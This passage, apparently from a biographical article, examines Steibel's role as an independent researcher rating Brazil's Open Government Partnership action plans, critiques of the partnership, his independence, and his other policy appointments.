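### Steibel's views and the institute's

Steibel's own arguments as director are harder to establish than ITS Rio's. His contributor profiles at Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, cover his posts and affiliations but not his opinions. One argument he did put his name to while at the institute is the warning about fragile participation in the 2017 article with Souza and Lemos.

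ITS Rio's publications don't necessarily reflect Steibel's views. In its 2017 guidelines, the institute promises members the freedom to express different opinions and rejects "top-down or ready-made perspectives". The same caution applies to its publications on artificial intelligence, which Lemos had named as one of the institute's fields in the 2016 annual report. By July 2026, ITS Rio's home page listed a report titled *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, on the design, functions and possible difficulties of such a body, with no author named in the listing. As executive director, Steibel may well have had a say in publishing the report, but that doesn't show that he agrees with its proposals.

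## Open government reporting and other policy appointments

By September 2015, while at ITS Rio, Steibel was also working for the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) of the Open Government Partnership (OGP), assessing whether the Brazilian government kept its promises to the OGP. He reported on the whole of Brazil's second and third plans. *Brazil Design Report 2018−2020* (Steibel, 2020) assessed the design of the fourth plan, and other researchers reported on that plan's results.

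### How the OGP assesses a government

Eight governments, including Brazil's, launched the Open Government Partnership (OGP) with nine civil society organisations in 2011. Governments join voluntarily but must first meet minimum standards on budget transparency, access to information, disclosure of officials' assets and citizen engagement. Each member then writes an action plan, usually for two years, that lists its commitments. In Brazil, a committee of ministries approves the plan, and the Comptroller-General's Office (CGU), a federal anti-corruption body, coordinates the work.

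An IRM researcher in each country assesses every commitment partway through the plan and again at the end. When Steibel reported on the third plan, the IRM used five ratings:

| Rating | What the researcher judges | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | How clearly the text describes activities that someone could check | None, low, medium, high |
| Relevance | Whether the text serves access to information, civic participation or public accountability, or uses technology to support them | Each value separately |
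| Potential impact | How much would change if the government did everything in the text | None, minor, moderate, transformative |
| Completion | How much the government has done | Not started, limited, substantial, complete |
| "Did it open government?" | How far government practice has changed | Worsened, did not change, marginal, major, outstanding |

Specificity, relevance and potential impact depend on the wording of the commitment, while the other two ratings depend on what happened. A commitment can therefore score high on one rating and low on another. In *Brasil*, his progress report on the second plan, Steibel (2017) rated the potential impact of "Digital Cities", a project that brought internet infrastructure to small towns, as transformative. He rated its relevance as unclear because better internet access doesn't by itself make a government more open.

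The IRM gives a star to commitments that are specific, relevant, potentially transformative and at least substantially complete. Until 2015, a moderate potential impact was enough. The second plan earned one star under the new rule and would have earned 13 under the old one, so the number of stars depends on the IRM's standards as much as on Brazil's performance.

### A commitment on public participation

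The third plan, for 2016–2018, included a commitment close to Steibel's earlier research. The federal government had many online tools for public participation, but they were scattered and few people used them. The Government Secretariat promised to bring them together on a single platform. It listed eight steps toward the platform's launch, starting with a working group, an inventory of existing tools and good practices, and a hackathon where citizens would help design solutions.

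Steibel (2018), in *Brazil Progress Report 2016–17*, rated the specificity of this commitment as medium because the steps were clear enough, but the text didn't specify who would take part in the hackathon or what features the platform would have. Steibel had argued in his research that officials should decide what kind of participation they want before they build a website, which the commitment didn't settle. He rated the potential impact as minor because the government planned to group existing tools together, not improve them. By mid-2017, the government had formed the working group and done most of the inventory but not published it, so he rated completion as limited.

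Steibel's *Brazil End-of-Term Report 2016–2018* (2020) found little further progress. The government told him it had included the good practices in a new standard for its websites, but he found no mention of public participation in the standard. Officials had dropped the hackathon because they had chosen the platform's tools themselves. They said a pilot website was under construction, but he found no evidence of it. He again rated the commitment's completion as limited and concluded that the commitment had not changed government practice.

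The only survey respondent and interviewee Steibel named for this commitment at the midterm was a government official, so the report lacks the views of the platform's intended users. His assessment also ended a few months before the commitment's November 2018 deadline. The low rating is still convincing because it rests on the absence of things anyone could have looked for, such as a published inventory or a working website.

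Under the second plan, the government had already launched Participa.br, a consultation portal that collected almost 17,000 comments by July 2014. Steibel had advised the government at the midterm to learn from that experience. The fourth plan did not include the commitment.

### Findings on the third plan

Government and civil society wrote most of the third plan together. Members of the public suggested themes and cast 678 votes on them online, and 105 people then attended workshops to draft the commitments. Steibel considered this a drastic improvement on the second plan, but found the result unambitious. He rated the potential impact of ten of the 16 commitments as minor, four as moderate and two as transformative.

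The plan also did not directly address party financing or corruption between government and business, a striking omission at a time when Operation Car Wash, a huge corruption investigation, was leading to the arrest of senior politicians and executives. Neither side had given these subjects priority in the consultation. Steibel attributed this to a process that favoured the topics participants brought with them, and he recommended redesigning it to encourage bolder commitments. That would be hard to do without giving somebody more control over the agenda, and civil society had objected to such control in the second plan.

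By the end of the term, the government had completed three of the third plan's 16 commitments, substantially completed seven, and made limited progress on the other six. The Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* of 2024 gives 62.5% for the third plan, which matches the ten out of 16 commitments that were at least substantially completed. It gives 72.3% for the fourth plan, probably a mistake for 72.7%, or eight out of 11, because no whole number of that plan's 11 commitments comes to 72.3%. The gap between the two plans is small, as two more completed commitments would have put the third plan ahead.

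Whether a government completed a commitment is a poor guide to the commitment's effect, because it may have been easy or pointless. The second plan included a letter telling patients about the public health services they had received. The government had finished that work in 2012, before the plan began, but the commitment still counted as complete. Steibel rated another completed commitment, which produced recommendations for running public meetings, as having no potential impact.

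Steibel (2017), in *Brasil Relatório Final do Período 2013-2016*, found that 44 of the second plan's 52 commitments (85%) were complete or substantially complete, but only nine (17%) had led to major or outstanding changes in openness. For the third plan, he counted three commitments out of 16 (19%) that had led to such changes. Completion fell by more than 20 percentage points between the two plans, while the share of commitments that led to major or outstanding changes stayed about the same.

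Steibel gave the top rating for openness to two commitments in the third plan. Under one, the Ministry of Education built a platform with 28,000 openly licensed teaching materials and began spending public money on such materials for schools. The evidence for this change was strong because it included a budget and a legal requirement.

The other was about public participation in the Pluriannual Plan, the federal government's main planning document. Officials drew up a method for involving civil society, tried it out in 11 agencies and improved the websites where citizens could follow spending and comment. Steibel rated the result as outstanding because there had been no clear way to take part before. This rating is harder to accept because he relied on two officials and one civil society representative, who also told him that participation was still limited to a few specialised organisations.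 He also received a critical response from an anonymous person, apparently from the government. He checked its facts but set aside its opinions because he couldn't verify who had sent it. The next Pluriannual Plan, which would have been the real test of the method, had not yet been written.

He also had few sources for the plan as a whole. At the midterm he invited 193 people to take part in a survey or interview. He received 21 survey responses from 19 people and held 11 interviews with eight people. He drew on official documents and attended monitoring meetings as well.

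The end-of-term report came out in October 2020, more than two years after the third plan ended. By then the fourth plan was well under way, so the final ratings came too late to shape it.

### Is the OGP a smokescreen?

Fraundorfer (2017), a political scientist at the University of São Paulo, argued in *The Open Government Partnership* that the governments of Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom had used the OGP as a smokescreen for secrecy and corruption.

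Part of his evidence was that the governments had promised what they were already doing. Most of the 32 commitments in Brazil's first plan were in preparation before the OGP existed, because the country was about to adopt an access to information law. Most of the first American plan came out of a 2009 directive from President Obama, and the British plan drew heavily on existing work on open data.

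Fraundorfer also found that civil society had little power in any of the three countries. Governments and civil society have equal numbers of seats on the OGP's international steering committee, but the national committees consisted of officials. Activists in Brazil told him the government had used them to legitimise a plan it had written itself. He contrasted the governments' speeches with their conduct elsewhere. Brazil was in the middle of a corruption scandal, the White House had exempted one of its offices from freedom of information rules, and British ministers were trying to restrict their own freedom of information law.

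This evidence supports the complaint that governments kept control and promised little new. It doesn't show that they joined the OGP to distract anyone, which is what "smokescreen" implies. A government can be sincere about open data and secretive about surveillance, particularly when different officials handle each. Fraundorfer's British case also includes a public register of who owns companies, which the IRM's researcher there considered potentially transformative.

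Fraundorfer cited Steibel's progress report on the second plan, but the two men explained the same events differently. The government consulted the public online in 2012 and in person in 2013, then chose the final commitments internally. Many organisations felt betrayed and left. Fraundorfer blamed the government's unwillingness to share decisions, while Steibel attributed the split largely to excessive optimism on both sides and to the government's failure to explain how it would make the final choice. Steibel also classed the drafting of the plan as "collaboration", the second-highest of the IRM's levels of participation. That seems generous, since the government took the final decision alone, although it did publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each proposal.

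The two accounts aren't fully independent. Fraundorfer's three Brazilian interviewees included a co-author of the IRM's report on the first plan, and the other two later answered Steibel's survey on the third plan. Fraundorfer's article stops before the third plan was developed. The joint drafting of that plan counts against his prediction that the Brazilian process would not recover, but the plan's modest results fit his view that the OGP had changed little.

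The Open Government Partnership's 2024 report on Brazil's fifth plan, for 2021–2023, shows mixed results. None of the 12 commitments produced significant early results, though nine produced moderate ones. The report's text lists eight commitments as complete or substantially complete, while a summary box lists nine. The government had cut the plan's implementation period from two years to one so that the next plan would match the priorities of the administration elected in October 2022.

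Environmental data was among the successes. Civil society organisations named 15 databases they wanted the government to improve, and the two sides agreed on 33 actions, some of which ran late. A commitment on open science also did well. However, officials never set up a planned council of open data users, and the IRM described the work on land records as part of a trend of ineffective commitments.

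The IRM thought one of the plan's main achievements was to keep officials and activists working together while relations between civil society and the executive were bad. If the plan had been a smokescreen, it would hardly have been worth the activists' time in those years. But the civil society working group still had no vote on the committee that ran the process, about a decade after activists first asked for equal status. The IRM is part of the OGP, which has an interest in showing that the partnership is useful, so the IRM's criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise.

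According to the 2024 report, the administration that took office in 2023 expanded public participation in the Pluriannual Plan for 2024–2027 and reported that 32,000 people took part. This shows that larger-scale participation was possible, but not that it resulted from the method Steibel had rated highly.

### Independence and the head of a policy institute

The OGP chose its researchers through an open call. According to Steibel, researchers could not have formal ties to the government or to civil society organisations directly involved in the OGP. The rule allowed staff of other civil society organisations, since excluding everyone who worked for one would have ruled out many people who knew the subject.

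Steibel disclosed his link to ITS Rio in the same passage. He does not list the institute among the organisations that helped write the third plan, so he seems to have met the rule. The institute had worked for the state government of Rio Grande do Sul in 2015, but the OGP plans he assessed were federal.

The rule covers formal ties and is less useful for the looser relationships that the head of a policy institute is bound to have. ITS Rio tries to influence federal technology policy, and Steibel was rating ministries that it might want to persuade or work with. He also accepted the government's invitation to independently monitor the election for the civil society working group, whose role he later assessed, and he disclosed this in a note. Neither fact suggests that he acted improperly, and several of his ratings were unwelcome to the government.

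As further safeguards, IRM staff and a panel of international experts reviewed each draft, then the government and selected civil society organisations could comment, followed by the public. This made a rating less likely to depend on one researcher's sympathies, but it also let the government argue for a better one.

For the second plan's progress report, Steibel deliberately consulted the government first and invited civil society to comment only after he had drafted his assessments. He posted the drafts on Participa.br, where the 52 commitments together received 201 views, or about four each. He wrote that he should have involved civil society from the start. For the third plan, he surveyed both sides and attended their meetings.

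### Fellowship, affiliation and council seats

Steibel's other appointments involved less public work, and their dates are less certain. The best documented is his open government fellowship at the Organization of American States, the regional body for the countries of the Americas. The author's notes in his IRM progress reports on the second and third plans both mention it. The report on the second plan was online by September 2015 and the report on the third came out in 2018, so he probably held the title for about three years. The fellowship gave him no authority over governments, and nothing indicates that he still holds it.

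His title at ITS Rio is "general coordinator" in the earlier note and executive director in the later one. If the earlier note's wording dates from 2015, he became executive director after that, not in 2013.

Steibel has also been an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society. Affiliates join its community of researchers but are not Harvard professors. His affiliation is separate from ITS Rio's work on Harvard's copyright course.

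Steibel also had an advisory role as a member of a World Economic Forum council. The Forum's councils bring together outside experts to discuss policy and suggest ideas, which are not binding on governments or companies. The affiliation and the council seat are known mainly from biographical notes, which often keep old titles and so are weak evidence that he still holds either position.

The National Data Protection Council, which advises Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, has a firmer legal basis. The ANPD enforces the country's data protection law and can fine companies that break it, but the council can do neither. Under the law, the council proposes guidelines for national policy, suggests actions to the ANPD, reports each year on the policy's progress, conducts studies, and holds public hearings.

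The council has 23 members from government, civil society, research institutions, business and labour. The president appoints them, and they are unpaid. Members from outside government serve for two years and can be reappointed once. The first members took office in 2021. The dates of Steibel's term are uncertain. Because the law limits members' terms, a profile that lists him on the council may well be out of date.
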